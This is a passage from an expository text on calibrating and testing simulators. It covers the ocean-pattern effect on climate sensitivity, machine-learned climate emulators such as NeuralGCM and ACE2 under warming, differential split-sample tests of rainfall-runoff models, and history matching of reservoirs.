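The one-line formula treats λ as a constant, but the planet's heat loss depends on where the ocean warms as well as how much. Climate scientists call this the pattern effect, which Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) study in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*. Warming in the western tropical Pacific helps the planet lose heat. Warming in the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean makes it harder for the planet to lose heat, partly because it reduces low clouds that reflect sunlight. Between 1981 and 2014, the western Pacific warmed strongly while the other two regions cooled. In the long run, scientists expect those two regions to warm more than the global average.

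The observed pattern therefore goes with a large λ and slow warming. Suppose the middle row of the table is correct for the past and the aerosol forcing is known exactly. The fitted λ is 1.22, and the formula predicts 3.7 °C of future warming. If the ocean pattern then changes and λ falls to 0.9, the warming will be 7 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 4.4 °C. This error, unlike compensation, is a case of misspecification. More data on past temperatures would make the estimate of 1.22 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.9.

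Adding the ocean pattern to the inputs would turn this changed relation into covariate shift, as adding the load did for the workshop. But the analyst would then need to predict the pattern.

*Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates how much assuming a constant feedback can affect the calculated committed warming, which is the warming that would eventually occur if the forcing stayed at its present level. The best estimate was 1.31 °C without the pattern effect and over 2 °C with it, although the size of the increase depended on the sea-surface temperature data used.

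### Models that warm too fast

A full climate model does not hold λ constant, because its simulated clouds respond to its simulated ocean. It can still go wrong if it simulates the wrong pattern of ocean warming. Armour and colleagues compared models from CMIP5 and its successor, CMIP6, with observations from 1981 to 2014. The models generally failed to reproduce the cooling in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and they tended to warm faster than the observed 0.18 °C per decade.

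Several earlier studies had used the rate of warming to estimate Earth's sensitivity. They fitted a line relating the models' sensitivities to their warming rates, then took the sensitivity at the observed rate as the estimate. Using this method with 59 models, Armour and colleagues obtained 2.7 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. The method assumes that models warm too fast because they are too sensitive. If the models share an error in the ocean pattern, some of the excess warming comes from that error instead.

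To separate the two explanations, Armour and colleagues compared two kinds of simulation from eight models. In one, the atmosphere interacted with a simulated ocean. In the other, the same atmosphere model received the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. They calculated each simulation's effective sensitivity for 1981 to 2014, which is the sensitivity the planet would have if the feedback of those years were permanent. With observed temperatures, the effective sensitivity averaged 2.1 °C and ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 °C, even though several of the models had a much higher equilibrium sensitivity. These values agree with a separate estimate of 2.0 °C from measurements of the planet's energy balance.

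Armour and colleagues then estimated how fast each model would have warmed with the observed pattern. The average correction was between 0.05 and 0.09 °C per decade, depending on the method, and it was larger for models with a high sensitivity. After the correction, all eight models were close to the observed rate, and their warming rates had little relation to their sensitivity. A model with a high sensitivity could therefore have produced the observed warming if its ocean had warmed in the observed pattern.

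Most of this evidence consists of corrections calculated for eight models. For a more direct test, Armour and colleagues used simulations in which other researchers had pushed one combined model towards the observed pattern. One set adjusted the winds over the far south to match observations, and another added meltwater from Antarctica. Both sets warmed more slowly than the unmodified model, which supports the explanation, but only for that one model.

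These results also complicate the tuning at the Max Planck Institute. A model that warms too much in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean will warm too fast globally, even with the right sensitivity. Tuning its sensitivity to match observed warming will then give a value that is too low, because it compensates for the error in the pattern. Whether this happened to MPI-ESM1.2 depends on how well it simulated the pattern, which its good fit to global temperature does not show.

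In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C for the equilibrium sensitivity and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Armour and colleagues argue that the upper limits were less well supported than they seemed, because the IPCC relied partly on recent warming. They still regard 2 to 5 °C as reasonable, since a separate assessment reached a similar range without that evidence, using the climates of the distant past and knowledge of individual feedbacks to limit high values.

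Nobody knows how long the observed pattern will last. It may fade and allow faster warming if it was mostly a natural fluctuation, but it could persist for longer if it was a response to human influence that the models fail to simulate. Armour and colleagues do not rule out either possibility.

### The record of past projections

Tuning can change a climate model's predictions only within limits. It does not change the model's equations for the movement of air and water or for the conservation of energy. Hourdin and colleagues list errors that persist across many models despite tuning, such as a false second band of tropical rain in the Pacific. The forcing from greenhouse gases is also fairly well known, and it will dominate future warming.

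The models have also been tested on predictions made before the outcomes were known. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent if the 95 percent interval for its difference from observations included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

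A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its authors guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate these causes, Hausfather and colleagues calculated the warming per unit of forcing and scaled it to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied response = (forcing from doubled carbon dioxide) × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

After accounting for differences in forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated the later warming by about 54 percent, but its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainties.

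The projections from the 1970s are especially good evidence because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades, so nobody could have tuned the models to a warming that had not yet appeared in the records. Still, several of these models projected temperatures close to the observations partly because errors cancelled. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, without a delay from the ocean, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. They also left out all greenhouse gases except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

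The record supports using physics-based models to predict global temperature a few decades ahead, under moderately stronger forcing than before. It is weaker evidence for the end of this century, when aerosols may be scarce and the ocean pattern may be different. Most of the years compared come from the period when the observed pattern slowed warming. The evaluation also covers only the global average, so it provides little evidence about rainfall or regional climate.

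### Whether a fit to tuning data confirms a model

Many climate scientists hold that data used for tuning cannot also increase confidence in a model, and they call such reuse double-counting. Steele and Werndl reject this as a general rule. Under Bayes' rule, a family of models M, such as one climate model with all its possible parameter settings, gives the data E the probability

P(E | M) = Σᵢ P(E | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ | M),

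where Mᵢ is the version with setting i. Tuning uses the data to compare the versions with one another. The same probabilities also determine the sum, and the family with the larger sum gains support relative to its rival. The data enter the calculation only once, although they serve both purposes.

In a 2002 study, for example, Harvey and Kaufmann compared models that included both natural and human causes of climate change with models that included only human causes. The versions that best fitted past temperatures all included both. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same data to tune the aerosol forcing, which limited it to between 0 and −1.5 W/m².

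The formula also shows why a good fit is weaker evidence for an easily tuned model. Suppose that physical knowledge restricts one family of models to warming of between 1.0 and 1.4 °C, while another can produce anything from 0 to 3 °C, with all values in each range equally likely. After tuning, both reproduce the observed 1.2 °C exactly. Before tuning, the probability density at 1.2 °C was 2.5 per degree for the first family and 0.33 for the second, so the observation favours the first by a factor of 7.5. This calculation requires a judgement about what each family would have predicted without knowledge of the observed warming, which is hard to make when developers chose the model's processes with the temperature record in mind. Steele and Werndl accept that it would be a mistake to count evidence again if it has already been used in this way.

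The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to construct a specific version of an accepted theory support that version but not the theory itself. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends a weaker preference for prediction. A successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that are hard to detect by inspection, in a way that a tuned fit is not. This is plausible for climate models, because few people can tell from the code whether a good fit comes from correct physics or from cancelling errors.

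In a later paper, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) find that the preference for confirming a model with data not used to tune it has some basis in statistical practice. Classical hypothesis tests can use the same data for tuning and confirmation, but cross-validation tests the model on data withheld from tuning.

For predictions, the dispute over double-counting may matter less than it seems. The three rows of the energy-balance table all give exactly 1.2 °C, so the total warming gives no reason to prefer one over another, whether or not anyone used it for tuning. Withholding some of the past data would not help if the withheld data came from the same conditions. Steele and Werndl raise a further problem for any attempt to judge how much confidence a model deserves overall. The judgement must allow for the possibility that every available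 model is wrong in a way nobody has thought of, and no one can calculate how probable the data would be in that case. The pattern effect was one such possibility until researchers recognised it.

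## Climate simulators with machine-learned parts

Machine learning can replace a climate model's tuned formulas for clouds and turbulence, or even the whole atmosphere model, with a function fitted to data. Training this function is a form of calibration. A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable parameters, called weights, or more, compared with a handful in a physics-based formula.

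### What the network replaces

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) used a simulator of an ocean-covered planet with a small, detailed cloud model in every grid cell. Such a model needs a lot of computing, so they trained a network to replace it and the calculation of radiation. Every half hour, for each column of air, the network takes in 94 numbers: the temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight and two heat flows from the surface. It returns 65 numbers: the rate of heating by clouds and radiation at each height, the rate of moistening by clouds at each height, four flows of radiation, and the rainfall. The rest of the simulator then calculates how the air moves.

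Rasp and colleagues fitted the network's 567,361 weights by least squares to about 140 million examples from one simulated year. The network ran about 20 times faster than the parts it replaced.

*NeuralGCM*, one of two newer systems that replace more of the simulator with learned parts, keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for everything the solver leaves out. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), NeuralGCM's developers trained the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. The user supplies sea-surface temperatures, sea ice and sunlight, but the model has no input for greenhouse gases.

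ACE2 replaces the whole atmosphere model with a network of 450 million parameters that can simulate about 1,500 years in a day (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, *ACE2*, 2024). It takes in the current state of the atmosphere and returns the state six hours later, which becomes the next input. The user also supplies the sea-surface temperature, sea ice and sunlight, and, in the version trained on ERA5, the carbon dioxide level (*Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, 2025). Other versions learned from the output of physics-based models.

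### Why the data constrain a network less outside their range

Warming raises the temperature and humidity of the air. Tropical temperatures vary little from day to day or year to year, so even moderate warming can produce tropical air that is hotter and moister than any in the training data.

The fitted weights may then have no useful relation to the truth. A common building block of neural networks returns max(0, x − c), which is zero up to a threshold c. Suppose x is temperature and all the training temperatures are below 30 °C. Adding a·max(0, x − 30) to the network's output changes none of its predictions for the training data, for any a, but it changes the prediction at 34 °C by 4a. The data can't determine a, so its value depends on the random numbers used to start training and on other details of the procedure.

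A formula with one physical parameter has no such spare term, so fitting that parameter to data below 30 °C also determines the prediction at 34 °C. The prediction can still be wrong, as it was for the machine with friction, but an analyst can see which assumption produced it.

Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, compared a neural network with linear regression, a less flexible method with far fewer adjustable parameters. They trained both on a simulated ocean planet 4 °C colder than a reference climate and tested them on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. In the cold climate, the network's mean squared error was 172, in the paper's units, against 288 for the regression. In the warm climate, which was outside the range of the training data, the network's error was 2,167, almost three times the regression's 759.

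### Early tests in warmer climates

Rasp and colleagues tested their network with oceans up to 4 °C warmer than those in its training data. At 4 °C, the main tropical rain band became blurred, unrealistic heating patterns appeared in the lower atmosphere, and temperature errors were large, especially in the stratosphere. Beucler and colleagues describe the same network as accurate for warming of 1 to 2 °C. When a regional change made parts of the ocean up to 3 °C warmer than anything in training, the network's errors in the average temperature of the lower atmosphere were less than 1 °C.

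O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the input into a group of similar training examples and returns their average output. A forest therefore can't produce values beyond those in its training data, which helps keep a simulator stable but prevents the forest from extrapolating a trend to new conditions. O'Gorman and Dwyer trained the forest to imitate a conventional formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, so they knew the correct output in every climate.

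In the climate that supplied its training data, the forest explained 82 percent of the variation in the formula's output. After the planet was warmed by 6.5 °C, the forest had no skill at predicting the heating from convection within about 25 degrees of the equator, roughly the zone where the average temperature of the new climate exceeded the highest average temperature of the old one. The simulated changes in tropical rainfall were far too large.

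Training on the warm climate and testing on the cooler one worked much better than the reverse. The forest's inputs describe a column of air but not its latitude, so air from the middle latitudes of the warm climate can stand in for tropical air in the cooler one. To check this explanation, O'Gorman and Dwyer trained a forest only on warm-climate air more than 25 degrees from the equator. It predicted the tropics of the cooler climate well but failed in the tropics of the warm climate.

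The warm climate still had no air like the polar air of the cooler one. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest was inaccurate at the cooler climate's poles, but convection matters little there. Rasp and colleagues' neural network replaced more processes. Trained only on the warm climate, it gave realistic results at the cooler climate's equator but failed at its poles.

Beucler and colleagues' results show the same asymmetry. The network trained on cold data had six times the error of one trained on warm data when tested in the warm climate, while the network trained on warm data had only 2.2 times the error of one trained on cold data when tested in the cold climate.

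### Changing the inputs

Some inputs exceed their old range only because of how people measure them. At a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals, typical of the sea surface, a kilogram of air can hold about 23.9 grams of water vapour at 28 °C and 30.1 grams at 32 °C. Suppose the hottest air in the training data is at 28 °C and the new climate has air at 32 °C. At 85 percent of the maximum, the vapour content rises from 20.3 grams to 25.6 grams, which is more than the 28 °C air could hold. The relative humidity is 85 percent in both climates, so a network that uses relative humidity receives a familiar input.

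Using relative humidity instead of vapour content as the input can also make the relation between input and output more stable. Suppose that rain starts when relative humidity exceeds 80 percent. At 28 °C, this threshold corresponds to 19.1 grams of vapour, so a rule learned at that temperature from vapour content alone would predict rain above 19.1 grams. The rule would wrongly predict rain for air at 32 °C with 21.1 grams, which has a relative humidity of only 70 percent. A rule based on relative humidity is right at both temperatures.

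In general, let h(x) be the new variable calculated from the original inputs x. The values of h(x) in the new climate must lie among those in the training data, and the output must depend on x only through h(x), in the same way in both climates. The second condition is easy to break. For example, if a tenth of the vapour condenses at 85 percent relative humidity, the air loses 2.0 grams at 28 °C but 2.6 grams at 32 °C. A network that received only relative humidity would predict the same amount at both temperatures.

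Beucler and colleagues changed three inputs. They replaced vapour content with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy of a parcel of air rising from near the surface. They also divided the heat that leaves the surface through evaporation by a measure of how far the air just above is from saturation, so the result depends mostly on the wind. They chose these transformations using a test with 4 °C of warming, then checked them with 8 °C of warming.

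With all three inputs transformed, the cold-trained network's error in the warm climate fell from 2,167 to 422. A network trained on the warm climate with the original inputs had an error of 362. Most of the improvement came from relative humidity. When the training data included both climates, transformed inputs also gave smaller errors in about 95 percent of comparisons.

The transformations helped less with changes they were not designed for. When Beucler and colleagues moved a network from the warm ocean planet to an equally warm planet with continents, the error was 1,354 with the original inputs and 1,241 with the transformed ones. Linear regression had an error of only 507. Evaporation from dry land depends on soil moisture, so dividing it by the dryness of the air does not give a stable quantity.

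All these figures also come from single predictions with correct inputs. In a running simulator, each error changes the next input, and a series of errors can push the inputs outside the range of the training data even if the climate doesn't warm.

### A network trained only on the present climate

Changing the inputs is not always necessary. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep‐Learning‐Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, trained a network with ordinary temperature and humidity inputs on one simulated year of the present climate, with realistic continents and seasons. They then ran it for ten years inside a climate model with oceans 4 °C warmer. The run was stable, and its temperature over land and ice averaged 0.54 °C above that of the detailed simulator that supplied the training data, while a conventional model's averaged 0.92 °C below.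 The two models' typical rainfall errors were almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.89 millimetres a day.

The run considerably overestimated cloud water, and its relative humidity high in the atmosphere differed from the detailed simulator's by up to 50 percent.

It is uncertain why this network extrapolated so much better than earlier ones. Its inputs include a record of the two previous time steps, and without this memory the warm simulation crashed after 10 days. But the present-climate simulation also crashed without it, after 28 days, so the test shows that memory keeps the simulator stable but doesn't show that it helps with warming. Continents and seasons may have contributed by giving the training data a wider range than an ocean planet with fixed conditions would. O'Gorman and Dwyer had suggested that seasons might help in this way.

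*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) compares the errors of networks trained on the cool season and tested on the warm one with the errors of networks trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. Where the warming is strong enough, the seasonal error is a useful guide to the error across decades. ClimSim, a widely used benchmark for learned cloud components, contains only ten years of an unchanging climate, so a high score on it is no evidence of accuracy under warming.

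### NeuralGCM and ACE2 over warmer oceans

A standard test of an atmosphere model is to warm the sea surface uniformly and leave carbon dioxide unchanged. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) uses this test with 2 °C of warming. It compares runs of AM4, a physics-based model, with ten-year runs of NeuralGCM, the ERA5 version of ACE2, and cBottle, which generates atmospheric states directly from sea-surface temperatures.

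| Model | Warming over land | Warming high above the tropics | Increase in extreme tropical rain per °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AM4** | Stronger than over the sea | Strong | 4.6% |
| **NeuralGCM** | Stronger than over the sea | Strong | 3.8% |
| **ACE2** | Warming in some places, cooling in others | Weak | 3.1% |
| **cBottle** | Too weak | Weak | 4.5% |

All three learned models increased average rainfall by roughly the right amount. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this response from the present climate, in which warmer air is also moister and moister air produces more rain. The models simulated radiation less reliably. In cBottle, a warmer sea made the planet gain energy instead of losing it, which would have caused runaway warming if the ocean had been able to respond. This error did not appear when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea, which resembles the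 natural variation in the training data.

NeuralGCM seems to have benefited from its conventional solver, which keeps winds and temperatures consistent with each other. It performed less well under larger warming. Han and colleagues describe a 2024 test with 4 °C of warming in which the simulated temperature drifted back towards its value in the present climate.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested a later version of NeuralGCM. They ran it for 36 years from three starting points, with oceans 2 °C and 4 °C warmer, and compared the results with those of seven physics-based models with oceans 4 °C warmer. In the physics-based models, the air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C per degree of ocean warming. In NeuralGCM, it warmed by 0.97 °C per degree when the oceans were 2 °C warmer and by 0.75 °C per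 degree when they were 4 °C warmer. The first 2 °C of ocean warming therefore raised NeuralGCM's air temperature by 1.9 °C, and the next 2 °C added only about 1.1 °C.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to missing land processes, which may explain part of the shortfall but don't obviously explain why the response weakened as the ocean warmed further. Physics-based models typically respond almost in proportion to the warming, so a failure to extrapolate seems likely. In one-year runs with average sea temperatures, the response weakened less, from 1.01 °C per degree with 1 °C of warming to 0.89 with 4 °C.

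Rainfall increased by 4.1 percent per degree in NeuralGCM and 3.4 percent in the physics-based models. The band of strong westerly winds in the southern hemisphere moved towards the equator in NeuralGCM and towards the pole in the physics-based models.

### Inputs that always changed together

ACE2 cools over land because the sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in the historical record, so the data could not separate their effects. This is a different problem from a temperature that is simply too high. Let s be the change in sea surface temperature and c the change in carbon dioxide, scaled so that s = c throughout the record. The formulas T = s and T = 0.4s + 0.6c for the warming T then fit the past equally well. If the sea warms by 4 units and carbon dioxide stays the same, the first formula gives a warming of 4 and the second only 1.6.

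Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* for a version of ACE2 trained on the physics-based model SHiELD and run under historical conditions. When they supplied the observed sea warming but kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the simulated air warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, much less than in SHiELD.

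NeuralGCM can have a related problem because it has no carbon dioxide input. Its stratosphere cools when the sea warms. The real stratosphere has also cooled as the sea warmed, but mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. Chen and colleagues think the network learned this correlation as if it were a physical effect.

### Training on simulated warm climates

A physics-based model can simulate a planet in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature vary independently, which nobody can observe. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, with the sea warming steadily by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days, they set carbon dioxide to a central level multiplied by a new random factor between a quarter and four. The central level was one, two or four times a recent value. They then trained a new version of ACE2 on a mixture of these runs, historical simulations and simulations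 of stable climates.

The new version reproduced SHiELD's local temperature changes with a typical error of 0.22 °C when the sea was 4 °C warmer and carbon dioxide was at historical levels. A version also trained on 90 years of simulation, but without the random runs, was clearly worse. The older versions used more data, 120 and about 132 years, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

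An earlier version of the model, trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide level, accurately reproduced a climate with three times the level. Rasp and colleagues had similarly found that a network trained on both a reference climate and one 4 °C warmer worked well at temperatures between the two. But when Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the atmosphere in the earlier version jumped almost at once to its final state, before the ocean had time to warm. The new version reproduced SHiELD's gradual adjustment.

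Physical laws can't replace this variety, because many wrong predictions still conserve energy. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), conservation laws should help models that combine physics and learning when conditions change. Clark and colleagues tested this by forcing some versions to conserve energy. The constraint slowed the unrealistic jump but did not remove it in versions without the random runs, and it made little difference to accuracy in versions with them.

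Even a long simulated history may lack some conditions. *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) reports on a version of ACE2 trained on one physics-based model's simulation of the historical period. The emulator's estimates of how the planet's energy balance responds to local ocean warming were mostly similar to the physics-based model's, but they differed significantly for some regions, especially the subtropical northeast Pacific. This may be because the simulation contained too few patterns of ocean warming. Such gaps matter for climate projections because the planet's energy balance depends on where the ocean warms as well as how much, which is known as the pattern effect.

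The price of simulated training data is that the network also learns the simulator's mistakes. Its error about the real planet is the sum of two differences:

(network − simulator) + (simulator − real planet).

The 0.22 °C measures only the network's error in copying the simulator, not the simulator's error about the real climate. Training on the simulator's output cannot reduce the second error. A perfect copy of a climate model with a sensitivity of 2.8 °C would also have a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, whether or not that is correct. Clark and colleagues report that SHiELD's atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre that its known energy flows do not explain, and they built the same unexplained heating into their network to match it.

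The choice of simulator can reduce the second difference. Detailed cloud models represent storms more realistically than conventional formulas do. Rasp and colleagues proposed running them briefly in the most extreme climates of interest, so that a network would only have to interpolate. They note that these models still contain tuned approximations for turbulence and for the formation of cloud droplets and ice.

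Training on observations, by contrast, can correct a simulator's errors about the present climate but provides no examples of a much warmer one. Clark and colleagues leave open whether a fully learned model can simulate the observed period more accurately than physics-based models and still respond plausibly to conditions that exist only in simulations.

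## Testing a calibrated simulator on conditions held back from the fit

Analysts often check a calibrated simulator by withholding some observations at random, fitting θ to the rest and predicting the withheld ones. This check can reveal overfitting, but like ordinary cross-validation it measures error under the conditions already in the data, so it misses any error that appears only under new ones.

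O'Hagan's simple machine shows how much a test on randomly held-back data can miss. The machine loses work to friction, which its simulator, θx for an effort x, leaves out. Fitting θ to unlimited data from efforts of 0.1 to 2 gives 0.605, and the simulator's error stays below 0.03 in that range. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so any random split would give a root mean squared error of about 0.25, the same as for a perfect simulator. At an effort of 6, however, the simulator's error is 0.63.

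### Splitting the data by condition

An analyst can instead withhold a whole set of conditions:

1. Divide the observations by something that will change, such as effort, rainfall or order size.
2. Calibrate the simulator on one part.
3. Use it to predict the other part.
4. Calibrate the simulator again, this time on the other part, and compare the two errors there.

The last step is to measure how much of the test error a better θ could remove. Suppose an engineer calibrates the machine's simulator on efforts of 0.1 to 2 and tests it on efforts of 2 to 6. Apart from noise, the mean squared error on the test range is 0.109. Calibrating the simulator on the test range instead gives θ = 0.529 and reduces the error there to 0.009. The difference, 0.100, is the excess that a better θ would remove, and the remaining 0.009 is the misfit.

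A simulator can fail this test even if some θ would work for both the fitted and the held-back conditions. Fitting the machine's simulator to efforts from 0.1 to 6 gives θ = 0.532, which keeps the error below 0.2 everywhere and below 0.12 at efforts up to 2. The low-effort data gave no reason to choose this value. Hydrologists commonly recalibrate on all their data after such a test, which would help here. But the test then applies to the calibration procedure, and the final θ remains untested on data outside its own fit.

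### River flow in wet and dry decades

Hydrologists have used tests of this kind for decades. Their rainfall-runoff models calculate a river's flow from rainfall and potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a series of tests that become harder as the model's intended use becomes more demanding. His differential split-sample test calibrates a model in one climate and tests it in another, for example by calibrating on wet years and predicting dry ones. Other tests in the series apply the model to a neighbouring catchment (the area that drains into a river). Klemeš regarded passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

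A change of climate sometimes makes little difference to a model's score. In *Crash tests for hydrological models*, Andréassian and colleagues (2009) tested the GR4J model on 600 French catchments, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The median score was 0.80 in an ordinary test on a second period, 0.79 in the differential test, and 0.55 when the model was moved to a neighbouring catchment. The small effect of climate may mean that the model works well across different climates, or that the French records contained too little contrast to tell.

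Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, therefore chose south-eastern Australia, where the climate varies more. They used daily records from 216 catchments, mostly covering 1974 to 2006, and three models with four to seven adjustable parameters. They calibrated each model on each ten-year window in the record in turn and tested it on all the windows that did not overlap that one, instead of selecting one wet and one dry period. This gave up to 156 tests per catchment.

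They divided each model's error in the test period by the error of the same model calibrated on that period, then subtracted 1. A result of 0.2 means that using parameters from another period increased the error by 20 percent. The error measure combined the accuracy of daily flows with the bias in total flow. These are the approximate median increases:

| Model | Similar rainfall in both periods | Calibration period 15% wetter |
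|---|---|---|
| **GR4J** | 18% | 30% |
| **MORDOR6** | 18% | 40% |
| **SIMHYD** | 20% | 30% |

The first column is a baseline, since parameters from another period do worse even when average rainfall is the same. For GR4J, about 12 of the 30 percentage points are associated with the change in rainfall. For MORDOR6, the median increase in error reached about 50 percent when the calibration period was 30 percent wetter than the test period. Errors grew less when models calibrated on dry periods predicted wet ones.

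Models calibrated on wetter periods overestimated river flow in drier ones, and models calibrated on drier periods underestimated it in wetter ones. The bias in total flow was typically about 20 percent when rainfall differed between the periods by 10 to 20 percent and potential evaporation by 1 to 2 percent. A water manager using these models to plan for a drier climate would therefore tend to expect too much water.

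These averages hide large differences between catchments. On the Rose River, GR4J's accuracy hardly depended on the calibration period. On Pranjip Creek, the model predicted more water when it was calibrated on wetter periods. Coron and colleagues could not explain the differences with the catchments' characteristics, although the worst cases had relatively little runoff for their rainfall. A hydrologist would therefore have to repeat the test for each river.

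The change in rainfall may not have caused all of the additional error. In most of the catchments, the 1980s were wet and the last years of the record were dry, so comparing wet and dry periods usually also meant comparing earlier and later ones. Land use and the quality of flow measurements may have changed between them. A drought from about 1997 to 2009 also changed the way rain became runoff in many of the region's catchments, often for years after the drought ended. For a model whose only inputs are rainfall and potential evaporation, this is a change in the relation between input and output, which weighting cannot correct.

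### One simulator, several experiments

Laboratory scientists can create different conditions themselves, whereas hydrologists have to wait for a dry decade. In *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy*, Shuttleworth, Lei and colleagues (2023) calibrate a simulator separately on each of several experiments. As in White's test, it is a sign of misspecification if the fits differ by more than noise can explain. Shuttleworth and colleagues then predict a new experiment with every fitted θ and take the lowest and highest predictions as a range.

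They illustrate the problem with a quantity that decays as exp(−t) + exp(−t/10). The simulator is a single exponential, θ₁ exp(−t/θ₂), which can match the curve over a short time but not over a long one. They fitted it to observations at four sets of times between 0 and 1.2. Apart from noise, the fitted θ₂ is about 1.9 for times from 0 to 0.1 and about 2.5 for times from 0.5 to 1, a difference much too large for the noise to explain.

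The range of predictions can still exclude the true value. At time 2, the four fits predict values between about 0.68 and 0.85, but the true value is 0.95. The fast component has mostly disappeared by then and the slow one remains, so every fit from earlier times predicts too much decay. The disagreement between the fits shows that the simulator is wrong, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the prediction error.

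Shuttleworth and colleagues' main application is the hERG channel, which carries potassium current across the membrane of heart cells and helps the cells reset after each beat. Drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so drug-safety assessments use simulators of the current. In an experiment, scientists apply a sequence of voltages to a cell and record the current. Shuttleworth and colleagues generated artificial recordings with a simulator in which the channel has five states. They then fitted this simulator and a different one with four states to the recordings from each of five voltage sequences.

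The five-state simulator recovered the correct maximal conductance, which sets the scale of the current, from every sequence. The four-state simulator's estimate varied between sequences but hardly changed when one sequence was repeated with new noise. With data from only one sequence, the four-state estimate would therefore have looked precise and trustworthy.

The test used a sixth sequence, which resembles the voltages in a beating heart. The range of predictions was narrow when there was little current and wide around the spikes at the start of each beat, where the four-state simulator was least accurate. But the true current often lay outside the range. This is probably because channels in the five-state simulator have to pass through the open state as they recover, which produces a spike of current, while channels in the four-state simulator can bypass the open state. All five fits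 have this bypass, so comparing them cannot reveal the error it causes.

The heartbeat sequence was a good test but a poor source of calibration data, because quite different parameter values gave almost the same current. Data that resemble the intended use may therefore constrain θ only weakly.

If the experiments have a natural order, the analyst can learn more from the trend in θ than from its range. For the simple machine, unlimited data give these values:

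| Efforts | Best-fitting θ |
|---|---|
| **0 to 2** | 0.605 |
| **2 to 4** | 0.560 |
| **4 to 6** | 0.518 |

θ falls by a little over 0.04 each time. Continuing the trend gives about 0.475 for efforts of 6 to 8, close to the correct 0.480, which lies outside the range of the three fitted values. This works because friction increases smoothly. A factory that slows down suddenly at 110 products a day would show no trend in data from smaller orders.

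### When the test is too mild

A simulator can pass a test on held-back conditions and still fail under the conditions it is meant for. If the engineer calibrates the machine's simulator on efforts up to 2 and holds back only efforts of 2 to 3, the largest error in the test is 0.12, but the error at an effort of 10 is 1.72. The mirror study held back temperatures above 400 degrees, but its data ended at 500 degrees, so its test doesn't measure errors at higher temperatures. In most of the Australian catchments, ten-year average rainfall stayed within about 10 percent of the long-term average, so the tests give limited evidence about how simulators would perform under a much larger decline.

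The test also loses value with repeated use. An engineer who tries ten versions of a simulator and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back conditions has used those conditions for calibration. Weighted cross-validation doesn't solve either problem, because it also needs observations at the new inputs.

### Good fits with bad forecasts

Oil engineers calibrate reservoir simulators to a field's past production, a process called history matching, and then use them to forecast later production. In *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value*, Carter, Ballester and colleagues (2006) tested whether a good match leads to a good forecast. According to Scientific American's *Why Economic Models Are Always Wrong*, Carter generated artificial data with a model, threw away the parameters he had used, and calibrated the same model to the data, so an exactly correct set of parameter values existed.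 A related study, *An analysis of history matching errors* (Tavassoli, Carter and King, 2005), used a layered reservoir with only three unknowns: how far a fault had displaced the layers, and a high and a low permeability (how easily fluid flows through the rock).

Carter and colleagues found that calibrated models could forecast poorly even when the model had no error. Adding a small model error could make it impossible to obtain a model with useful forecasts. They also found no way of telling which calibrated models would forecast well.

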